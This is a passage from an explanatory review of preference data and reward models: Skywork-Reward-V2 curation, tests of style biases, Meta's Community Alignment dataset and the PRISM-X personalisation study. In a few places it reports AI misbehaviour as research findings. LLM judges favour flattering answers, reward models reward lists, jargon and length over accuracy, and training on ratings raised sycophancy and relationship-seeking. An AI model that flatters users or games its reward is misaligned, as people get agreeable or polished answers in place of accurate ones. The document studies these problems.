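Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on the votes themselves in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets in the same way and tested every model on seven benchmarks. One benchmark consists of other Arena votes. Another, RM-Bench, tests whether the reward model prefers a correct answer to one with a small error, while controlling the style of both.

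| Trained on | Arena votes | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Arena comparisons | 69.4% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
| 55,000 Arena comparisons | 67.1% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| A preference mixture made for the OLMo 2 models | 63.1% | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| All the datasets combined | 65.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% |

Reward models trained on the two Arena datasets predicted Arena votes best but did poorly on nearly everything else. Some of their advantage on Arena votes may come from repeated questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of December 2024 prompts recurred word for word in January 2025. The rest presumably reflects what Arena visitors like, and the low RM-Bench scores suggest that a reward model learns visitors' taste in presentation more readily than their ability to spot errors. This fits the earlier WorldPM result, in which correcting for length and formatting made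 a large difference on Arena votes.

### Five features, one at a time

A long answer with headings may win because of its length, its headings or its greater thoroughness. To separate such causes, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The features were length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness.

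A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, for instance by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Rewriting always changes a few other things, so the comparison is between the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, which had not been rewritten.

There were 100 prompts for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues then compared the human verdicts with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. They report two measures:

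- skew, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the added feature;
- miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The first number sounds worse, but people liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. Even that agreement is less impressive than it looks. If people and models each picked the list 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on

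2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 0.188

or about 19% of pairs. So the reward models had learned that people like lists, but not much about when they don't.

The clearest errors were about jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A coin would have done better. On flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, while the language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. (Flattery in Arena votes comes up again below, with reaction buttons.)

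All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, an earlier Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these preferences as human, although Liu and colleagues say the Skywork training data mix human and synthetic preferences.

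The 65.5% preference for lists in the training data and the model's 89.5% skew toward them aren't comparable, so they don't show that training amplified the preference. Skew measures how often the model scores the answer with a given feature higher, regardless of the margin. If the whole imbalance in the data became a fixed bonus for lists, that bonus would be ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. When two answers are otherwise equal, even that small bonus would put the list ahead every time, for a skew of 100%.

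After RLHF with β at 0.1, this bonus would multiply the odds of the list by about 600.

The jargon result is harder to trace to the training data. The imbalance there is slight, at 54.4%, yet jargon produced one of the two largest disagreements between the reward models and people. The models may have picked up some of their preference for jargon from their underlying language models, or jargon may tend to appear alongside some other feature of winning responses.

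### How far retraining helped

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by adding examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. For jargon, this produced pairs in which a plain good answer was preferred to a bad answer full of jargon. They mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

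| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The method worked for features the models had liked much more than people did. The models had not liked lists and flattery much more than people did, and retraining pushed them too far the other way. We would expect this because the feature always appears in the losing answer in the training examples, which teaches the models that lists are bad rather than irrelevant. The increases for lists and flattery are also small enough to be partly chance, with only 100 human-judged pairs per feature. GPT-4o produced the training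 examples by the same kind of rewriting used in the test, so the large improvements may not carry over fully to jargon and vagueness as people naturally write them.

### Keeping 26 million pairs out of 40 million

Liu and colleagues attempted something more ambitious. They collected 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources, over 99% of them containing text written by language models, and tried to work out which labels to trust. The older Skywork dataset was their starting point. The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with roughly these steps:

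1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer would need.
2. Human annotators judge some of the pairs. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but the final decision is theirs.
3. The team trains a reward model on machine-labelled pairs, tests it on the human-labelled ones and looks for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong.
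4. Several language models label these new pairs, after seeing similar examples with human labels.

In the second stage, which needed no further human work, the team trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. It kept a public pair if both this model and either the language models or the best first-stage reward model agreed with the original label. The team kept 26 million pairs in all.

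Fewer than 20 annotators made roughly 100,000 judgements over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week. Many developers could afford that much labelling, though few could afford to label 26 million pairs by hand.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data had brought almost no improvement, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the difference.

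Liu and colleagues also compared ways of curating the data, using an earlier collection of 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores after the eight rounds of the first stage:

| Curation | Keeping only trusted pairs | Also adding distrusted pairs with their labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | not tested |
| Language models and a reward model | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| The same, guided by human labels | 79.0% | 83.0% |

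Human guidance therefore added 4.8 points, or 8.5 with the reversed pairs. The gain depended heavily on what the annotators did. In a separate one-round experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, much as Arena visitors do, improved the starting score of 71.0% by 0.4 points. Giving them the descriptions from step 1 raised the gain to 1.1 points. Letting them use search engines and language models under the full protocol raised it to 3.2, so most of the gain came from checking the answers.

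In a sample, people agreed with the filter on 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. Wang and colleagues had argued that the Stack Exchange votes they discarded were real preferences in the opposite direction. Here, most of the reversed labels seem to have been mistakes, at least by the standard the annotators were told to apply. The two findings don't conflict, because most of the text in this collection came from language models, while forum votes come from people.

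### Whether high scores mean the style problem is solved

RM-Bench gives the most direct evidence that curation reduces the influence of style. The correct answer is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in its easy pairs, matches it in the normal pairs, and is less elaborate in the hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork data, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
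| V2 data, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2 data, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2 data, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2 data plus reversed pairs, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The older model did worse than guessing when style favored the worse answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) found nearly the same weakness in a new reward model trained on the same older pairs. The new model scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. The weakness is mostly gone in the best V2 models. The curated data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because Qwen and Llama models of the same size were trained on the same 26 million pairs and still scored 16 points apart on the hard pairs.

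A reward model could score perfectly on the hard pairs and still have a style bias. For example, a model that gave 3 points for being correct and 0.64 for using a list would choose the correct answer in every hard pair, but it would still favour the list when both answers were correct. RM-Bench measures whether style outweighs correctness, but chatbot users often choose between two correct answers.

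Chatbots that Liu and colleagues trained with their reward models scored higher than chatbots trained with the older ones. But language models score the answers on the chatbot benchmarks they used, including ArenaHard, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges have strong style preferences of their own. The only reward models they tested were trained on the older Skywork data, so an obvious next step would be to run the V2 models on the same rewritten pairs. Other researchers evidently suspect that the V2 models still have biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests three of them for persistent biases, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes another among the five reward models it tries to correct.

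A more basic problem is that a preference pair does not record why one answer won, which Liu and colleagues call a fundamental flaw in today's preference data. They considered having language models describe how the answers in each pair differ, but doing so for millions of pairs would have cost too much. In early trials, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Stating the desired qualities beforehand helped, though they consider these trials too preliminary to build on.

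Liu and colleagues' curation also favours questions with clear answers. They estimate that about three-quarters of the pairs are objective, and annotators discarded any pair they could not decide. For the rest, annotators followed guidelines written for each pair instead of their own taste, which Liu and colleagues admit may leave out minority preferences. So curation has made public pairs much more useful for teaching a reward model which answer is right, but it has helped less with choosing between two good answers in different styles. People have most reason to disagree about those choices, and the discarded pairs might have been informative about them.

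## Community Alignment: when the answers on offer are too alike

An annotator can choose only among the answers on the screen. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". (This Zhang, who worked at Meta, is not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*.) Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular reply about giving grief time. If the model that writes the candidate responses always gives secular ones, a devout annotator will pick the best secular reply, and the label will look like everyone else's. Recruiting more devout annotators doesn't fix this, because nobody ever compares a religious reply with a secular one. The reward model will still give a religious reply a score, but only as a guess based on other text.

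Developers usually produce candidates by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times on the same prompt and letting chance vary the wording. Each run is independent of the others. If the model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, the probability that at least one of four candidates is religious is

1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15

and the other 85% of comparisons carry no information about a preference for religious replies.

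### A survey in five countries

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to check whether people differ in ways that models' answers do not. The polling company YouGov recruited participants to match each country's adult population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the US. The 60 prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, such as which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each person saw 20 prompts, with four answers to each.

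Three of the four answers differed in values by design. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote short answers from different perspectives, and the team picked one for each end of a value dimension and a balanced one in between. The fourth was Llama's default answer. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

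- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put reason and individual choice first and are more open to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values stress autonomy, diversity, the environment and a say in decisions.

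People scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer and 0 for an answer from the opposite end. Each person's score on a dimension was the average over their choices. In every country, the scores centred on the middle and spread out in all directions. The countries hardly differed from one another. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the everyday prompts, since the original dimensions came from questions on subjects such as God, abortion and national pride.

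Then 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one from the survey and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. In English, nearly all the scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way less strongly, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards the other side. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

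### What the 41% measures

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-minded than every model.

This does not mean that only 41% of people liked the models' answers. Participants chose Llama's default over the three hand-picked answers 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. The main analysis leaves out all of these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which gave that side two chances to win. Including them shifts the scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country remain on the survival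 side.

Leaving out the default choices also means that each score rests on very little. Of the 20 prompts a person saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. In the US, roughly 39% of those choices counted, which leaves two or three per dimension. Suppose everyone had picked at random among the three hand-picked answers, three times per dimension. Then 17 people in 27 would score at or above the midpoint on one dimension, and the share doing so on both would be

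(17/27)² = 0.40

The lowest model scores seem to lie near the midpoint, so random picking could produce a figure close to the published 41%, and we can't tell from it how much of the spread among people is stable taste. Each model's score also averages over far more prompts than each person's, which makes the models look more tightly clustered than the people. But chance does not explain why all 21 models lean in the same direction, and that lean is what matters when choosing candidate responses.

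The AI judge is also unlikely to explain it. On the hand-picked answers, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. Random errors would pull the models' scores towards the middle, but a consistent error could push them to one side. The accuracy test also covered only answers of two or three sentences, while the models' free answers were often much longer.

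Zhang and colleagues call the lean an "algorithmic monoculture", a term for many systems producing the same outcomes. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any finding of monoculture depends on how much agreement one expects beforehand and on which models and questions one includes. An example from medicine supports this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the values behind clinical decisions and found substantial differences among frontier models, with no evidence that they varied less than physicians did. Meta's results may also not describe current models, because the newest ones in its comparison, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

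### Asking for four answers at once

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is simple:

1. The developer gives one model the user's prompt and asks for four responses that "represent diverse values".
2. The model writes all four in a single reply, so each one can depart from those before it.
3. Software splits the reply at a marker, and the annotator sees four separate answers.

They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. On the survey prompts, the share of four-answer sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%. The request mentioned neither value. Coverage of the other two values did not fall.

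Drawing more independent answers would be a slow way to get the same result. If every prompt is alike, 15% coverage implies a rate of 4% per answer, so a developer would need 23 answers to reach 60%, which is too many to ask an annotator to compare. If the rate varies between prompts, the developer would need even more.

One of the survey prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four separate runs, GPT-4o said "Of course!" every time and asked what was on the user's mind. We could learn almost nothing about a user from their choice among these answers. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one suggested that the user might need human contact, another offered to talk through the task, another recommended just starting for five minutes, and the last remarked that life isn't all about productivity. None of these is especially traditional or survival-minded, but we could learn something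 about the user from which one they chose.

The difference arises partly because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, can describe a range of possible answers but do not reproduce it from one call to the next. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when such models should pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of separate calls give the same option. In Meta's tests, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

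According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), previous research most consistently attributes the similarity of model outputs to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. In a small-scale example, Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO on Reddit preferences roughly halved the variety of Llama's summaries. If a developer collects new preferences on answers generated separately by such a model, training on earlier preferences will therefore already have narrowed the range of those answers.

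*DivAlgo* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Asking a model for diverse solutions widened the range of algorithms more than pooling solutions from different models did, though solutions written by people still varied more.

### Training on both kinds of candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the choice of candidates affects what a model can learn. For the opening prompts of PRISM conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, they prepared three sets of candidates: answers that Llama-3.3-70B generated separately, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and four answers that Llama generated together.

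No human preferences entered this experiment. GPT-4o labelled every set as if it were an annotator who cared about just one of the four values, and it later judged whether the trained model expressed that value more than the original model did. Using one judge for both jobs makes sense here, because the question is whether training can pick up the labeller's taste, whatever that taste is. (On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, this version of the judge scored 85.8% on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension.)

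These are win rates against the original Llama-3.1-8B for the same model after it was trained to imitate the chosen answers and then trained with DPO. A rate of 50% means no change, and the standard errors are about one percentage point.

| Value to learn | Llama's separate answers | Answers from 21 models | Llama's four answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
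| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

A single model asked to give varied answers did better than 21 models that answered independently. Ordinary answers already express secular-rational and self-expression values, but the last column is higher for these too, because a preference for them shows up only when the alternatives express different values.

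Zhang and colleagues also tried imitation alone, GRPO, and putting ten past choices in the model's prompt, and they repeated everything on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They conclude that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from existing kinds of data, and that negatively correlated sampling helps with every method and value. Both claims are a little too strong. Every form of fine-tuning on the answers from 21 models gave win rates of 60–65% for survival values, so those answers carried a weak signal. And with ten survival-minded choices in its prompt, the smaller Llama won 42.8% of comparisons using the varied candidates and 49.4% using the original PRISM ones.

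The GRPO results need careful reading because the training settings often differed between datasets. GRPO's reward came directly from the judge, which compared each new answer with one from the dataset, and models trained on the less varied sets tended to collapse into refusals. To prevent this, the team often made the penalty for departing from the original model (the β of the first section) four or more times larger for those sets than for the varied one, which alone would hold back learning. The varied set still did better in a case where the penalties were equal. When the smaller model was learning traditional values, the win rate was 51.2% with Llama's separate answers and 82.7% with the varied ones.

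Some of the gain may also come from the model stating its values outright. Asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, the smaller Llama, after seeing ten secular-rational choices from the varied set, opened with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and twice called itself a critical thinker. A judge looking for secular-rational values will almost certainly notice that, but a user who holds those values may not want to hear about them. When the team later collected human preferences, it told the model to leave out openings of this kind. The training experiments used the earlier wording, so they don't show how large the gain would be without such statements.

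No experiment here trained a separate reward model, so the evidence that one would benefit from varied candidates is indirect.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The dataset's annotators came from the same five countries as the survey participants but were a separate, less representative group.

| | Survey | Community Alignment |
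|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruitment | YouGov, nationally representative | A data-labelling platform, at $28–90 an hour |
| Prompts | 60 prepared prompts | Prepared prompts and the annotators' own |
| Answers on offer | Three hand-picked and Llama's default | At first, three that Llama wrote together and its default; in later turns, four written together |

About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, which gives three preference pairs, but the pairs share a winner and carry less information than three separate judgements would. The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. If they complied, this settles, for this dataset,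 a question about professional annotators that Lambert lists as open.

In Community Alignment, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts, but MultiPref already had four judgements per pair. Having ten is still an advance, because researchers can use them to estimate how a population divides over one set of answers. However, the published procedure does not include asking anyone to judge the same answers twice, so the dataset lacks the repeat measurements needed to separate stable taste from noise.

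The team based the prepared prompts on the kinds of request that had divided people most in the survey, so the dataset probably overstates disagreement about ordinary requests. It also told the model that drafted the prompts to avoid mental and emotional health, politics and several other sensitive subjects, so a prompt like the grieving user's in the opening example was unlikely to be included. Annotators could still raise such subjects in their own prompts, since the instructions invited them to discuss something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics.

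Recruitment fell short of the plan. In the US, 77% of annotators had completed post-secondary education, and in India 69% were men. People over 55 had such trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, even to judge answers in Hindi, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. A second round of recruitment targeted the underrepresented groups, and Meta marked a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The subset is not balanced by education or politics, either of which could well affect whether people prefer traditional answers.

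The method is also limited because all the variety in the dataset comes from Llama-3.3-70B. A "traditional" answer is one model's approximation of what a traditional person wants to hear, and if all four answers misrepresent a religious custom, the annotator must again choose the least bad. Zhang and colleagues accept that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. A preference dataset has a serious fault if two such broad dimensions can't be learned from it, but success on those two doesn't show that the method brings out other differences.

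### What later studies found in the data

Other researchers have started using the dataset to model particular countries. *PALMs* (2026) machine-translates the non-English conversations into English and trains one model per country. The survey gives little reason to expect large national differences on everyday requests, so this approach may depend on the more personal prompts. *PLURAL* (2026), a rival dataset about values, uses Community Alignment as a baseline but keeps only the annotators' own prompts, because the prepared ones may carry no clear signal about values. That leaves 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, whereas PRISM had nine participants from India and one from Brazil.

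*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. In the English part of Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of the pairs studied and less agreeable in 15.7%, so the labels do little to directly train a reward model to favour agreement. They are weaker evidence of whether the annotators prefer agreement. Llama had been asked to vary the values in its answers, not how far they agreed with the user, and in the remaining 67.8% of pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, so those choices can't reveal such a preference.

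Community Alignment takes all its answers from one model, which does prevent a reward model from learning to recognise a popular chatbot's style and prefer it regardless of content. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on 25 overlapping portions of a dataset. They measured memorisation of each preference pair by how much more confident the models were in the human's choice when the pair had been in the training data. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the two answers.

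The reward models seemed to rely on a different shortcut there. They did much worse on unseen choices by annotators with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom were recruited in the second round. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models memorised an accident of data collection. They found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that would explain the errors. But because education and recruitment round overlap so closely, the results fit another explanation equally well. Less educated annotators may prefer different answers, and a reward model trained mostly on other people's choices gets theirs wrong. In that case the second round did what Meta wanted, and the errors reflect differences in preference that the reward model has failed to learn.

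It is less clear whether the dataset supports rewards for individual annotators. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding personal terms to a shared reward, even for annotators with more than 200 preference pairs each (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026).

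## PRISM-X: personalised models judged by the people they were trained on

Eldagla and colleagues looked for personal differences in choices that annotators had already made. A more demanding test is to train a chatbot on someone's ratings and then let that person use it. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 530 people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier.

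### The PRISM ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Samples of 300 each from the UK and the US roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers would not fill the remaining places. The dataset still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. About 65% of participants were white, 42% came from the UK or the US, and everyone had to know English.

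Participants first completed a survey about their demographics and values, in which they also wrote in their own words how an AI model should behave. They then held two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four chatbots from a pool of 21 answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn.

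This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The clashing scores for identical greetings described earlier come from these conversations. Participants were given no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers told the chatbots to stay within 50 words so that participants wouldn't lose patience and to keep differences in length from affecting the ratings.

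PRISM gave some reason to expect that personalisation would help. If people in the US sample saw the most popular chatbot beside three others picked at random, they would choose it only 45% of the time. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. But the top-ten rankings also shifted considerably across random samples of 100 people, so part of this variation is noise. The qualities people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the ones they rewarded in conversation, so stated preferences alone may be a poor basis for personalisation.

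### Ten weights per person

The method for learning an individual's taste comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. (This Li is not the Li of *PluriHarms*.) A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, and the method adds ten extra tokens that correspond to no real words. In the version used for PRISM-X, it works like this:

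1. All users share ten building blocks, V₁ to V₁₀. Each block is as long as ten tokens.
2. Each user i has ten weights, one per block. The weighted sum is the user vector: eᵢ = wᵢ₁V₁ + … + wᵢ₁₀V₁₀.
3. The software places this vector in front of the user's message, as if the message began with ten invisible words.
4. Training adjusts the blocks, the weights and the language model together, using the user's preference pairs.

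The training objective is DPO with a second term:

loss = α × L(eᵢ) + (1 − α) × L(e₀)

L is the ordinary DPO loss on one preference pair, given the vector in brackets, and e₀ is a generic vector not tied to any user. The first term trains the model to favour the user's preferred answer when given that user's vector. The second trains it to favour the same answer when given e₀. PRISM-X set α to 0.5, which weighted the two terms equally. The model uses e₀ for anyone who has never rated anything.

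Only the ten weights are specific to one person, so people with similar tastes help to shape the blocks they have in common.

Li and colleagues showed that the method can separate simple, opposite tastes. They relabelled ten annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. An empty summary is ideal for someone who always prefers the shorter one, though the training data contained none.

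### A blind comparison of four models

In September 2025, each returning participant compared four models:

- a generic model, Llama-3.1-8B as Meta released it for chat;
- a pooled model, the same Llama after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- an individual model, trained on the same ratings with user vectors and running with the participant's own vector;
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant and had no extra training.

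Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted model, chosen at random. The versions had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the description of the participant included either only demographics or also the participant's stated wishes and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices.

Participants did not know which model was which. In each of four rounds, they wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each of the four models and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. Three rounds used the same kinds of conversation as PRISM. The fourth was about emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not included.

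The table gives the results, with the odds and ratings relative to the generic model. An odds ratio of 1.46 means a participant's odds of picking the model were 1.46 times the odds of picking the generic one.

| | Individual | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being the favourite first answer | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
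| The same, with length held equal | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking best after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same, with length held equal | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rating out of 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| The same, with length held equal | +3.3 | +2.5 | 0 | −2.0 |

Training on PRISM ratings clearly helped. The advantage was about as large on emotional wellbeing as elsewhere, where both trained models had odds of roughly 1.6 of ranking best. Ratings of 21 older chatbots therefore improved a newer one two years later and on an unfamiliar subject. The benefit transferred fairly broadly, although the judges were some of the same people who had supplied the ratings.

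### How small the personal gain was

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. The gap of 3.3 percentage points between the individual and pooled models' first answers was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons). After full conversations, participants ranked the individual model above the pooled one 51% of the time (± 2 points).

The ratings show a significant difference of 1.5 points out of 100, but this result depends on how technical failures are treated. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had more of these than the others. The main analysis keeps the failed conversations and adjusts for them statistically. The gap shrinks to 0.9 points when Kirk and colleagues drop the failed conversations, to 0.7 when they drop every round with a failure, and to 0.4 when they drop every participant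 who met one. With a standard error of about 0.7, none of these three smaller gaps would be convincing evidence of a gain from personalisation.

Also, no participant tried a model running with someone else's vector, so even a reliable gap could come from the extra trainable tokens rather than the participant's own ratings.

There are several possible reasons why individual training added so little:

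- PRISM has about 18 rated turns per person, which is not much for estimating a taste, even one described by ten weights.
- Answers of about 50 words leave little room for differences in depth, structure or point of view.
- The pooled model may personalise to some extent without a vector, as Kirk and colleagues point out. If people who ask about a subject tend to want similar answers on it, the question itself gives away some of their taste.

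The candidate responses may be another reason, since in the Community Alignment experiments a model learned much less about values from PRISM's responses than from responses written to differ. PRISM-X also used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might make better use of the same vector. The study cannot distinguish any of these explanations from the simplest one, that people mostly agree on what makes a good short response.

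The 530 people who returned were 35% of the original participants and closely resembled the full group, though they were somewhat older (26% were at least 55, compared with 20% of the original group). Only 14 came from Asia. A pooled model trained mostly on Western ratings should suit mostly Western judges, so the experiment was unlikely to show whether a user vector helps people whose tastes are unusual in the dataset.

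PRISM-X is informative because it includes a comparison with a pooled model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also tested personalisation on real users. After learning from ten responses per user, its method won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. That win rate includes the effect of any changes that would please people in general. In PRISM-X, the individual model beat the generic one 59% of the time, and the pooled model, which used no information about the individual, did so 58% of the time.

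### Length and the prompted model

The answers differed in length despite the 50-word instruction. First answers from the two trained models averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 from the generic model and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of a participant picking an answer by 1.57.

Controlling for length removes about two-thirds of the individual model's advantage on first answers, measured in log-odds, and nearly all of the pooled model's. Kirk and colleagues interpret the remainder as a sign that user vectors capture more than a preference for longer text. That may be right, but the individual model's remaining odds ratio of 1.14 has a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.29, and after full conversations both trained models have the same odds ratio, 1.19.

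Holding length equal may also remove some of what participants actually preferred. Longer answers had already scored higher in PRISM, so the models learned a real feature of the ratings, and some participants surely wanted more than fits in 50 words. In the later measures, length is partly a result of preference, because people may talk longer to a model they like.

The same adjustment removes the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings, so the profile probably did less harm than the raw results suggest. These results are also weak evidence about the best current products, since the prompts were simple and the models small. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the four prompted versions minimal, but the 70-billion-parameter versions scored 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones. That gap is as large as the individual model's advantage over the generic model,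 which suggests that something other than the profile strongly affected the result.

Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model, which had no information about them, scored 5.5 points higher than the generic one. The prompted model, which had a description of them, scored 3.9 points lower. In 79% of rounds, the first answer that felt most personal was also the one the participant liked best. Users' impressions are therefore a poor test of whether a model has adapted to them.

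### Rewarding flattery along with substance

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits to find out what the training had changed. Training on PRISM raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting like a friend and fostering emotional connection) by 0.63, and specificity (concrete and tailored content) by 0.46.

People rewarded all three. With length and the other traits held equal, a one-point rise in specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher. The figures were 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying each trait's rise by its effect gives a rough idea of what training gained from it:

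- specificity: 0.46 × 4.88 = 2.2 points;
- sycophancy: 0.50 × 2.25 = 1.1 points;
- relationship-seeking: 0.63 × 1.11 = 0.7 points.

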